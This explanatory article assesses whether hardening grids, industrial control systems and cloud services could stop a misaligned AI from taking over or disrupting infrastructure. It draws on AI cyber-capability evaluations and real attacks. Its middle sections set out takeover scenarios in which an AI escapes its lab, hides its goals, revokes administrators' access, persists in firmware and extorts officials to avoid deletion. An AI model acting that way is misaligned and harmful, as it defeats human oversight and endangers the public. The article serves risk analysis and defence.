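# Software hardening as a barrier to misaligned AI seizing critical infrastructure

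## What is being defended, and what does hardening mean?

Software hardening is the practice of changing programs and computer systems so that fewer attacks on them succeed. Security engineers have done it for decades to defend against criminals and foreign governments. Some proposals for surviving misaligned AI now rely on hardening power grids, industrial plants and cloud services enough that an AI trying to take them over would fail. Misaligned AI means an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An AI that attacks a water utility on a criminal's instructions is doing what its user wants, so it falls outside this definition, though it would look for the same ways in as a misaligned AI.

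These proposals mostly aim to protect operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the reference guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many of the differences between OT and IT to the fact that programs running in OT act directly on the physical world. A mistake in OT can therefore cause physical damage, such as a burst pipe, and not just a corrupted file.

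### From the operator's screen to the breaker

Suppose an operator in a utility's control room wants to disconnect a power line at a substation 80 kilometres away. She clicks on the symbol of a circuit breaker, a large switch that can interrupt the current. Her click sends a request to a control server in the same building, a computer that stores the latest readings from every site and sends out commands. The screens, the server and their software make up the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which operators use to monitor and control equipment from a distance.

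The server sends the command to the substation over a radio link, telephone line, fibre or satellite. There, a programmable logic controller (PLC) or a similar device called a remote terminal unit receives it. A PLC is a small industrial computer that operates valves, pumps, breakers and motors. The device closes a circuit, which opens the breaker and stops the current. A sensor registers the breaker's new position, and the control server collects that reading the next time it polls the site, perhaps five to sixty seconds later.

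Most of the time, the PLC runs without human input. It reads its sensors, compares the readings with a target value, adjusts the equipment and starts again, in cycles that last from milliseconds to minutes. People supervise and change the targets when needed.

An attacker can therefore interfere at several points along this path. False readings on the screen can lead the operator to do the damage herself. Control of the server lets the attacker issue commands that look like hers, and access to the PLC lets the attacker change its program or target values directly (many PLCs carry out any command they receive, whoever sent it). SCADA systems usually have spare servers and links, but Stouffer and colleagues warn that this redundancy may not be enough against a deliberate attack. A backup server that runs the same software has the same weaknesses.

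Cutting the link between a control room and its equipment is less disruptive than taking command of the equipment, because a wind farm that loses contact can keep generating under its local controllers, while a breaker that receives a valid command to open will open. On 29 December 2025 attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large heat and power plant in Poland. Their aim was purely destructive, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. The industrial security company Dragos found that the attackers had disabled communication and control equipment, some of it beyond repair, but that no outage followed (The Hacker News, *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid*, 2026). Dragos could not tell whether they had also tried to send operating commands.

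### Where the office network meets the plant

Operational technology (OT) used to run on specialised hardware, use its makers' own protocols and have little contact with outside systems. Companies then connected it for ordinary commercial reasons. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies, lists live analysis, maintenance before a part breaks, and remote monitoring and administration. Hammer, a blogger who works from official US records, gives the examples of a supplier logging in from another state and a crew of two running a plant that once needed six.

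In a typical layout, the company's office network can reach the control centres because managers and billing staff want production data. Engineers can also reach field sites remotely to diagnose and repair faults. Careful operators put a buffer zone between the office and control networks, where an intermediate server handles every exchange so that no traffic passes directly between them. Some also install a one-way gateway, whose hardware can send data out of the plant but physically cannot let any in.

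Attackers use these connections heavily. TXOne Networks, which sells industrial security, traced 96 per cent of the OT incidents of 2025 to a break-in on the IT side, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. A vendor counts only the incidents it hears about, so the exact number deserves little weight, but individual cases followed the same route. In February 2020 ransomware, which is malicious software that encrypts files until the victim pays, spread from a US gas company's office network into its control network and disabled the screens that staff watch. Hammer recounts from the official record that the attackers never touched the PLCs and the company never lost control. It still shut its pipeline for about two days because staff could no longer see what the pipeline was doing.

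### Relays, and why a grid has to balance

Power grids have another layer of automation that works without SCADA. A fault is an unintended path for current, such as a short circuit after a lightning strike, and the current through it can wreck equipment. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on its part of the network and signals a breaker to open when the readings indicate a fault. Together, the relay and breaker can isolate a fault in one to three cycles of the grid's alternating current, according to IEEE's *Power Systems Protection*. On a 60-hertz grid that is 17 to 50 milliseconds, too fast for a person or a control room to intervene.

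*Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, defines dependability as the certainty that a relay will trip when it should. Security, in this engineering sense, is the certainty that it will not trip when it shouldn't. An attacker could exploit a failure of either kind. A relay that does not trip during a fault leaves a transformer or generator carrying a current that may destroy it, and a relay that trips for no reason disconnects a healthy line. Relays may also sit idle for long periods, so a defect or tampering could stay hidden until a fault occurs.

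Relays help the defender because they act on local measurements, so they still protect a line when an attacker hijacks the operator's screen and pushes the line beyond its limits. But modern relays are themselves small computers, often with a network connection to the control server, and an attacker who can change their settings can remove that protection.

The second peculiarity of a grid is that supply must match demand at every moment, because the wires store almost no energy. When customers draw more power than the power stations supply, the difference comes from the kinetic energy of the spinning generators, which slow down and lower the grid's frequency. If a 60-hertz grid's spinning machines store four seconds' worth of its full output and 5 per cent of supply is lost, the frequency begins to fall at 0.05 × 60 / (2 × 4), or roughly 0.4 hertz per second. The factor of 2 is there because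 kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. If nothing responded, the frequency would drop a few hertz and generators would start to disconnect in well under half a minute.

Low frequency causes vibrations that can permanently damage equipment, so many generators disconnect automatically. The Department of Energy's *How it Works* explains that each disconnection cuts supply and lowers the frequency further, in a cascade that may collapse the grid. Operators keep generators in reserve to prevent this, some of which can raise their output within ten minutes. If the reserves aren't enough, operators deliberately cut off customers. In February 2021, when power stations in Texas failed in extreme cold, the state's grid operator had utilities rotate blackouts over three days. After a complete collapse, engineers perform a black start, restarting the grid from generators, mostly hydroelectric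 and diesel, that can start without outside power.

### A cloud service in three layers

Grids and plants increasingly depend on rented computers. A transformer in a substation may stream measurements to its manufacturer's website, which probably runs in a cloud provider's data centre.

The bottom layer of such a service is software that separates customers from one another. One physical machine may hold the programs of many customers, so a program called a hypervisor divides it into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer and cannot access the others. The identity system is above this layer and checks who is making a request and what that person or program may do. The control plane creates, configures and deletes customers' machines and grants access. When a customer orders a new machine, the identity system checks the order, the control plane chooses a physical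 computer with spare capacity, and the hypervisor there starts the virtual machine.

How far a break-in spreads depends on which layer is breached. A hole in the hypervisor may expose the other customers on the same physical computer. Someone who steals credentials can do whatever their owner could. The control plane is much like SCADA on a power grid, because its commands reach every machine below it and those machines accept them as legitimate.

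### Flaws, and ways in that need no flaw

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use. For example, a program might set aside 64 bytes of memory for the name of a pumping station and copy in whatever name arrives, without checking its length. A 200-byte "name" overwrites the next 136 bytes, which may hold something the program relies on, such as the address of its next instruction. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw, in this case by filling those bytes so that the computer runs the attacker's code. A patch is a corrected version of the program. It protects a system only after it is installed, and Stouffer and colleagues advise OT operators to test patches under field conditions first, which takes time. The exposure window is the time from when an attacker can first use a flaw until the patch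 is installed.

Many attackers don't need a software flaw because they can log in with a password. In November 2023 hackers took over a controller at a water booster station outside Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was reachable from the internet and still had its factory password. The operators took it offline and ran the station by hand. A joint advisory from government agencies later counted at least 75 hijacked controllers of the same make in the United States, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater systems. Hammer claims that in all the confirmed cases at American water, pipeline and power sites, attackers relied on a default or shared password or a remote login that someone had left on. That is one writer's reading, and it doesn't apply to Poland, where Dragos concluded that the attackers had exploited software vulnerabilities as well as exposed devices.

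Attackers can also get in through suppliers. A utility lets its equipment makers log in for maintenance and installs the updates they send, so whoever controls a supplier may be able to use that access or send malicious updates. In April 2026 Itron, which sells smart meters and related equipment to more than 7,700 utilities in 100 countries, discovered an intrusion into its network. According to TechTarget, Itron reported no access to customer data and no disruption to its operations. Attackers target suppliers with this many customers because compromising one could give them a way into many utilities.

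### The methods and the fallbacks

Three hardening methods dominate the proposals. In a memory-safe rewrite, programmers replace code in languages such as C, where they must check memory limits themselves, with code in languages such as Rust, whose built-in checks stop a program from reading or writing memory it should not touch. The oversized station name would then cause an error message or a crash instead of running the attacker's code. In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification of what a program must and must not do, then produce a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets it. The proof covers every input the specification allows for, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. Faster patching shortens the exposure window because vendors find and fix flaws sooner and operators install the fixes sooner, but it repairs the existing code only one flaw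 at a time.

Operators have two fallbacks if software fails despite hardening. Islanding means running part of a power grid disconnected from the rest, on its own generation. Manual fallback means running equipment by hand when its control system cannot be used or trusted, as the crew at Aliquippa did.

None of the three methods deals directly with stolen passwords, since even a flawless program accepts a valid password from an intruder. Partly for this reason, Steffenson, who manages infrastructure security research at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, argues for a different emphasis in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*. He wants operators to identify the functions that cannot be allowed to fail and engineer them so that a digital attack cannot cause their worst failures, which would limit the harm a successful intruder could do. He thinks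 defending software is also necessary, but that defenders may be close to the limit of what they can achieve that way.

### What an attacker may want

Attacks on infrastructure can serve different aims, and a defence against one may do little against another. One aim is disruption, which means stopping a service. During the same December 2025 campaign in Poland, attackers entered the control network of a second heat and power plant, serving 50,000 residents, in an attack that CERT Polska (2026) later made public. They stopped three PLCs and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. The stoppage was short and no customer lost power, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN*.

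Coercion means threatening to stop a service to get something. In October 2026 an intrusion disrupted billing and telephones at the Sangre de Cristo Electric Association, an electricity cooperative in Colorado. Topping (2026), in *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado*, reports that the extortion group INC Ransom claimed to have stolen data and threatened further disruption. Such a threat can work even if the group never gains access to a circuit breaker, as long as the victim believes it might.

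Lasting control means running a system for one's own ends over a long period. It is the hardest goal for an attacker, who has to stay in place while the owners look for intruders and try to remove them. The nearest recent example is control of small devices, not a power grid. In August 2026, US authorities disrupted a China-backed operation that had used hijacked internet-connected devices for years against power companies, the Department of Energy and other targets, according to court records that Jones (2026) describes in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*. On Hammer's reading of the official record, no cyberattack has yet blacked out the US grid or taken control of a US gas pipeline.

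## What would a misaligned AI gain from infrastructure, and how large an attack would it need?

Most people who attack infrastructure want money or an advantage over a rival state. A misaligned AI would have another reason, because it runs on servers that depend on infrastructure and that people can switch off. Holden Karnofsky builds his argument on this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He asks whether AI systems could win if they turned against people, assuming they cooperated with one another and had only the abilities of skilled human workers.

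### Compute, leverage and paralysis

Training a large AI system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trains the first AI able to do any remote worker's job could use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number equals 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The estimate depends on cost forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036, so it could be far off. Even a tenth as many copies would be more than ten times the size of the US armed forces.

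Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by attacking or shutting down the few places where most of the servers stand. The copies would therefore need machines that people can't find or won't dare to attack or shut down. He suggests that they could exploit security holes at the company running them and make their activity look like normal work, or pay human allies to rent servers in the allies' names. The first approach would require access to a cloud provider's identity system or control plane, and the AI would have a strong reason to keep the infrastructure running.

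An AI could also use infrastructure as leverage. Karnofsky expects it might threaten political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, argues that an AI able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish on its own could be a new superweapon, potentially causing harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons. The group is discussing governments that own such an AI, but an AI acting for itself could make the same threat.

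Governments might sit out a blackout rather than give in to the attacker. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) compares cyberattacks with hurricanes and finds that past blackouts brought no significant civil unrest. Cyber damage is also often reversible. But a hurricane doesn't return once repairs are finished, whereas a utility may be unable to tell whether an intruder is still in its network. An attacker's leverage therefore probably depends more on whether it can strike again than on how bad the first outage was.

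Paralysis would help an AI by slowing the people trying to stop it. They would have to notice the attack, agree on a response and reach whoever can disconnect the right machines. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, coordinates the national response but has no clear power to direct other departments in a crisis. An attack on several sectors at once would probably disrupt digital communications too, which would make the lack of clear authority a bigger problem.

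*An AI could disrupt infrastructure even without a hostile aim.* *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI revokes administrators' access and keeps optimising, unaware that it is undermining core functions. Officials pull systems offline, but the AI persists in backups and in firmware, the software built into devices. The playbook estimates the cost by supposing that Hurricane Maria had hit the whole United States. Maria cost Puerto Rico about $90 billion, or 87 per cent of a year's output, and left people without electricity for months. The comparison does not indicate how likely the scenario is.

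### Striking early or waiting

An AI's choice of target would also depend on when it acted. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, contrast two cases. In one, a "blitz", an AI escapes from the laboratory during or soon after its development. It may be better than any person at hacking but only about as good as people at long-term planning. It attacks power, finance and communications, and perhaps extorts money or help, to create enough chaos to survive. Afterwards it pays or blackmails people to do physical work for it.

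In the other case, companies and governments deploy the AI widely and come to depend on it. It hides its goals, gains control of factories and other physical resources, and attacks only when it can quickly overwhelm human resistance, perhaps with biological weapons or large numbers of robots. Infrastructure would matter in this case because the AI would already be helping to run it.

A common objection to the blitz is that a capable AI would wait until it was sure of winning. Barten and Martin reply that an AI expecting deletion might prefer a small chance of success to none. It might also have a narrower goal than taking over the world, or misjudge its odds. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance. But an AI that expected its successor to share its goals would lose little by waiting. Nobody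 has evidence that settles this, and Barten and Martin say current thinking about such threats relies on analogy and thought experiments.

Hardening is much more directly relevant to the blitz, where the AI has to break in, than to an attack after a long deployment, when the AI may already hold valid credentials from its owners.

### An AI would need the grid too

An AI that destroyed the power grid could destroy itself. Data centres have batteries and diesel generators for outages, but the generators need fuel, which people deliver by road. Chips wear out, and the factories that make new ones need steady power and supplies from many countries. The American grid is expanding partly to meet the AI industry's demand for electricity. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting undersecretary of energy, says this growth gives adversaries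 more to attack.

An AI that wanted to wreck the grid would therefore behave differently from one that wanted to control it. If it wanted chaos, it would have to keep its own servers powered, for example by blacking out one region while its copies ran in another. If it wanted leverage, it would do best to threaten damage and rarely cause it. If it wanted to keep the grid for its own use, it would have to protect the equipment, stay hidden and leave supply and demand in balance.

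Keeping control of a power grid through software alone looks very hard while people still do the physical work. Line crews repair the wires and drivers deliver the fuel. Operators who notice an intruder can disconnect the control network and send staff to work the breakers by hand. An AI would need human allies or robots to overcome this, which is why Karnofsky's scenarios include so much bribery, blackmail and robot-building. An early attacker would have few of either. Disruption and coercion are therefore the more realistic dangers from a blitz, while lasting control is mostly a risk in scenarios where people have already handed over much of the work to AI.

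### What attackers have managed so far

In December 2016 attackers cut power to part of Kyiv with malware designed to attack a grid without a person sending each command. According to UC Santa Cruz (2024), this was the first known blackout of its kind and affected one-fifth of the city's residents. Crews restored power after about an hour by manually closing the breakers the malware had opened. The malware also tried to disable protective relays, which could have let the restored current damage equipment and might have prolonged the outage. This step was harder than opening breakers, and it failed because of programming errors.

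The attackers who struck Poland's wind and solar farms in December 2025 reached many sites but caused no outage. *GRID-MRI* (2026) simulates an attack based on that one, using a standard test model of a grid in which nine solar plants supply 1,540 megawatts. In one scenario, the attacker cuts communications with six plants, which then have to disconnect, and the grid loses 1,115 megawatts. In the worst case, it loses all nine plants. The most important difference from the real attack is that the Polish grid kept its supply when the farms lost communications. A plant's owner can decide in advance, as part of its design, whether it keeps generating when it loses contact with its operator.

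The most recent and most disputed case is the blackout in Caracas on 3 January 2026, when US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. US officials credited a cyberattack, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. They said most residents lost power for only a few minutes, while some neighbourhoods near the military base lost it for three days (Goodin 2026, *Why I'm withholding certainty that "precise" US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity*). But photographs and videos show serious physical damage to at least three substations, as Brumfield reports in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*. If explosives caused the longer outages, then a cyberattack by one of the world's most capable cyber powers cut power for only a few minutes.

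Unlike these attackers, Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese government, has mostly tried to stay inside the networks it enters. In February 2024 the agencies reported that the group had kept access to the office networks of some infrastructure companies for at least five years and had stolen little of the information that spies usually seek. In a speech quoted in AVEVA's *Powering through cyber threats*, Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said that China was developing the means to "physically wreak havoc" on American infrastructure whenever it chose. Auburn University also cites reports of Chinese code in the networks that power US military bases.

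Volt Typhoon has caused no known outage, so nobody outside the group can say how much of this access would work in an attack. It is still the closest precedent for an AI that gains access and waits to use it. It suggests that an intruder can remain in a utility's office network for years, but it doesn't suggest that the intruder could run the utility's equipment for even a day against the wishes of its staff.

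### A week without power for 100 million people

In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published by the AI policy institute GovAI in July 2026, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that people using AI to attack the US grid would have to black out some 100 million people for a week to cause a catastrophic $100 billion in damage. That is about ten thousand times the disruption of the worst grid cyberattack so far.

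The arithmetic supports him. A hundred million people for 168 hours is 16.8 billion person-hours. The usual benchmark is the 2015 attack in Ukraine, which cut power to 225,000 customers, according to the law firm Hunton, for between one and six hours, according to LMU (2026) lecture notes. That is at most 1.35 million customer-hours, and 16.8 billion is about 12,400 times as much. A customer is a connection, which may serve a whole household. With 2.5 people per connection, the ratio falls to about 5,000, and if the average outage also lasted only three hours, it is about 10,000. If code alone had cut off 50,000 people in Caracas for three days, that would be 3.6 million person-hours, and the ratio would be about 4,700.

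The estimate works out to about $6 per person-hour ($100 billion over 16.8 billion person-hours). At that rate, a $10 billion attack, which GovAI considers qualitatively easier, would need 1.7 billion person-hours. The table compares these targets with real outages, using the longest plausible duration for each outage.

| Event | People affected | Duration | Person-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
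| Kyiv, 2016 | about 600,000 | 1 hour | 0.6 million |
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers | up to 6 hours | 1.4 million (customer-hours) |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 (not an attack) | about 60 million | up to 24 hours | 1.4 billion |
| $10 billion attack | 100 million | 17 hours | 1.7 billion |
| $100 billion attack | 100 million | 1 week | 16.8 billion |

The Iberian blackout of April 2025 is the most useful comparison. It began as a technical failure, not a cyberattack (Feingold and Beato, 2025, *Iberian blackout*), and cascaded across Spain and Portugal. Operators had restored almost all supply by the next morning. Even counted generously, this blackout, one of Europe's worst, comes to a twelfth of what GovAI's scenario requires, so an attacker who triggered a similar cascade would still fall far short.

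GovAI examines two ways to cause a prolonged outage. One is to physically damage critical grid equipment. Manufacturers build large transformers and many generators to order, and a replacement can take months or longer, so the outage could continue after the attackers had gone. But the attackers would have to defeat the protection at each site and destroy so much equipment that operators could not manage with the rest.

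The other is to trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it. The attackers disconnect enough generation or transmission at once that the grid's automatic protection shuts down much of the rest. That protection also prevents damage to most of the equipment, so operators can begin restarting the grid within hours. For the outage to last a week, the attackers would have to keep disrupting the restart from inside the grid's networks while every available engineer searched those networks for them.

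Van der Merwe finds no single narrow technical bottleneck on either path. Attackers appear to be limited by operational capacity, meaning the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Some of the team must break in, others must understand how each utility has arranged its equipment, and the attacks must all work at the same time. The United States has about 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so a few hundred targets would be a small share. But the attackers in Ukraine spent six months studying their targets before cutting power for a few hours.

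Another estimate shows why an attacker would need a cascade. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a team from one of the world's leading cyber institutions attacking a regional utility with about 500,000 customers. It estimates that tens of thousands of customers would lose power for between several hours and several days. If each such attack cut off 100,000 people, reaching 100 million would take a thousand attacks, and each outage would have to last the full week.

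Batteries International reports modelling by Gridlock in which an attacker who compromised about 400 grid batteries, 29 per cent of national capacity, could black out the whole United Kingdom. Gridlock is a vendor with a commercial interest in the problem. It estimates damage of £2 billion to £10 billion, which at $6 per person-hour implies an outage of roughly 7 to 34 hours, well short of a week. The number of targets is still within GovAI's range, but an attacker might not have to break into each battery separately if one company manages many of them remotely.

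### The Lloyd's scenario

Long before GovAI's report, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge described an attack of similar size in their 2015 scenario, *Business Blackout*. Malware damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington DC without power (summarised in Insurance Journal). Most places get their electricity back within days, but others wait several weeks (Knake 2017). The total cost is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

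Lloyd's estimated a higher total cost than GovAI for slightly fewer people, at about $2,600 per person against $1,000. Much of the gap is probably because Lloyd's included output that the economy would lose over the following five years.

The scenario's engineering is harder to accept. Fifty generators make up about a tenth of the region's capacity. Losing them could start a cascade, but would not by itself keep the power off for weeks while the other nine-tenths still worked. The scenario assumes the outage lasts because utilities hold back from reconnecting until they know what destroyed the machines. Companies do sometimes act this cautiously. The American gas company hit by ransomware in 2020 shut its pipeline for two days although it had never lost control of it. It is much less clear that dozens of utilities would stay that cautious for weeks, with hospitals short of power and governors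 pressing them to reconnect, unless the attacker struck again each time they tried.

The Cambridge researchers judged the scenario to fall within the once-in-200-year probability that insurers should prepare for, according to NBC News's *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Cost $1 Trillion*. This estimate is a judgement because there is no record of such attacks to count, and it predates AI systems that could write working exploits.

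### Do the limits on human attackers apply to an AI?

Van der Merwe's estimate of scale also applies to attacks by a misaligned AI, because the cost of a blackout depends on the grid and the economy, not on who caused it. His finding about operational capacity is less likely to apply, because an AI that can run thousands of copies of itself can use them as staff.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), a RAND essay, gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had large strategic effects. Attackers cannot predict the results with confidence, they work under complicated secrecy rules, and they lack enough experts. Sulmeyer argues that AI will relieve the shortage of experts, which has been the most important limit. A misaligned AI would also have no secrecy rules to follow. Running more copies of the AI would help less with predicting results.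 Thousands of copies could read stolen manuals and network diagrams in parallel, but none could rehearse the attack on the real grid without revealing it. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, so if one misunderstands a type of relay, the rest probably will too.

Detection is the other limit that more labour does not remove. Suppose an attack needs 200 separate intrusions, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of alerting the defenders. The probability that all 200 go unnoticed is then 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. If each intrusion has only a 0.1 per cent chance of discovery, the probability rises to about 82 per cent. So a modest difference in how well utilities detect intruders could decide whether a very large attack is feasible, provided that a utility that detects an intruder warns the others in time.

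*Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders may lack the money to run the most capable AI across everything they have to protect, while an attacker can afford to concentrate it on a few weak points. This advantage shrinks in an attack on hundreds of targets, since the attacker also has to pay to cover many systems. An AI running on stolen servers may not pay at all, but a large theft of computing power is easier to notice.

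The strongest reason to doubt GovAI's constraint is that many organisations can share one supplier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, which in 2024 grounded flights, forced hospitals to cancel surgery and stopped banks from processing payments, at a cost of more than $5 billion. The failure spread without any coordinated attack because the supplier's updates reached all those organisations automatically. Most of the affected machines were office computers, and grid equipment is more varied and takes updates much more slowly. But where many utilities depend on one supplier, the number of separate targets overstates the difficulty of attacking them.

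In GovAI's analysis, Van der Merwe argues that the most capable states may already be able to mount a $100 billion attack, but that fear of retaliation or escalation holds them back outside wartime. An AI has no cities or population to lose, but it does need servers, and the natural response to an AI attack would be to shut down every data centre that might host it, including many running harmless systems. An AI that placed any value on continuing to run would have reason to avoid provoking this. But the AI in Barten and Martin's blitz has much less to lose by attacking, because it expects to be deleted anyway.

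Van der Merwe also argues that an AI able to help unskilled people carry out a $100 billion grid attack would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. This applies at least as strongly to a misaligned AI, which could choose the least defended field and could still try biology or fraud if the grid were hardened.

The dollar threshold applies least well to a misaligned AI. GovAI measures economic damage to determine when an AI developer should adopt costly safeguards, but economic damage is a poor measure of whether a misaligned AI has got what it was after. An AI that wanted only to copy itself onto servers beyond its developer's reach might do almost no economic harm at first. An AI seeking leverage would need one convincing demonstration and continued access, which might do less economic damage than a bad storm. An AI seeking paralysis would need to cut communications for as long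 as officials take to find and isolate its servers, which could be hours or days depending on how well they had prepared.

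## How good are AI systems at attacking infrastructure today?

Much of the best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested AI models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its hardest tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model starts with some access and works alone towards a goal such as taking over every machine.

### Simulated networks and a simulated plant

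One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's office network. The attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a human would need 20 hours. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours for an expert, so these times are rough. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

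The earlier paper shows how quickly models improved. AISI gave each one 10 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. A larger budget requires more computing power but no extra skill from the person running the model, and an AI on stolen servers might get that computing power for free.

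A second range, "Cooling Tower", is closer to infrastructure because it simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In early 2026 the best models completed fewer than two steps on average. Mythos Preview also failed in April, but it got stuck in the office IT part of the range, so the failure revealed little about its industrial skills. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

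| Range | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones (office network, weak defences) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | finished 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | finished 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | finished 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | did not finish |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | finished 3 of 10 |
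| Zero Energy (office network, stronger defences) | GPT-5.6 Sol | did not finish |
| | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | finished every completed run |

Zero Energy is the range most relevant to the argument about hardening, because AISI gave it stronger security controls and did not plant a way in. AISI spent five months building it. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The range simulates the IT network of a commercial research company, so it contains no pumps or breakers.

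AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks, and nobody was defending the network. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Many small water utilities would probably be easier targets than Zero Energy, at least when it comes to their office networks.

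### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also sets models shorter tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a single system, and estimates how long an expert would need for each. It then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert time, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, though AISI says it can't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the time horizons that the research non-profit METR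 measures for general software work.

The estimates are weakest for long tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI knows the model's horizon is long but not how long. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

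### Attacks on real products

A simulated network may contain mistakes that a real one wouldn't. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, avoids this problem by testing them on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers tests it worked on with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI classes Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

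But Astra solved none of the challenges in Irregular's hardest category, and Irregular says that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. One of Astra's discoveries shows why layers of defence help. Astra found a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code, and used it to run its own code. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which confines an attacker who gets that far. With the sandbox on, as it normally is, Astra would have needed a second flaw to escape it.

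Irregular also tested evasion, the skill of avoiding detection. Astra scored 52 per cent, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. If that holds outside the laboratory, AI systems are improving faster at breaking in than at staying hidden. That would favour defenders, but only at utilities that monitor for intrusions.

### Planning an attack on a plant

In October 2026 the cybersecurity company Frenos published a study of how well AI models plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Frenos gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to plan the steps to a specific objective (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). The 16,980 tests consisted of 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs (Yeni Şafak, *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure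 attacks in 90% of attempts*).

Three commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models did so in 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best from outside the United States reached 36.2 per cent and the best American one reached 5.2 per cent.

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests or explain the wide gap between supposedly frontier models. Some of the lower scores may reflect refusals to help with an attack rather than a lack of skill. Frenos also sells security, so it benefits when utilities are worried. But its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers used a fairly simple setup and that better tools could have raised the scores.

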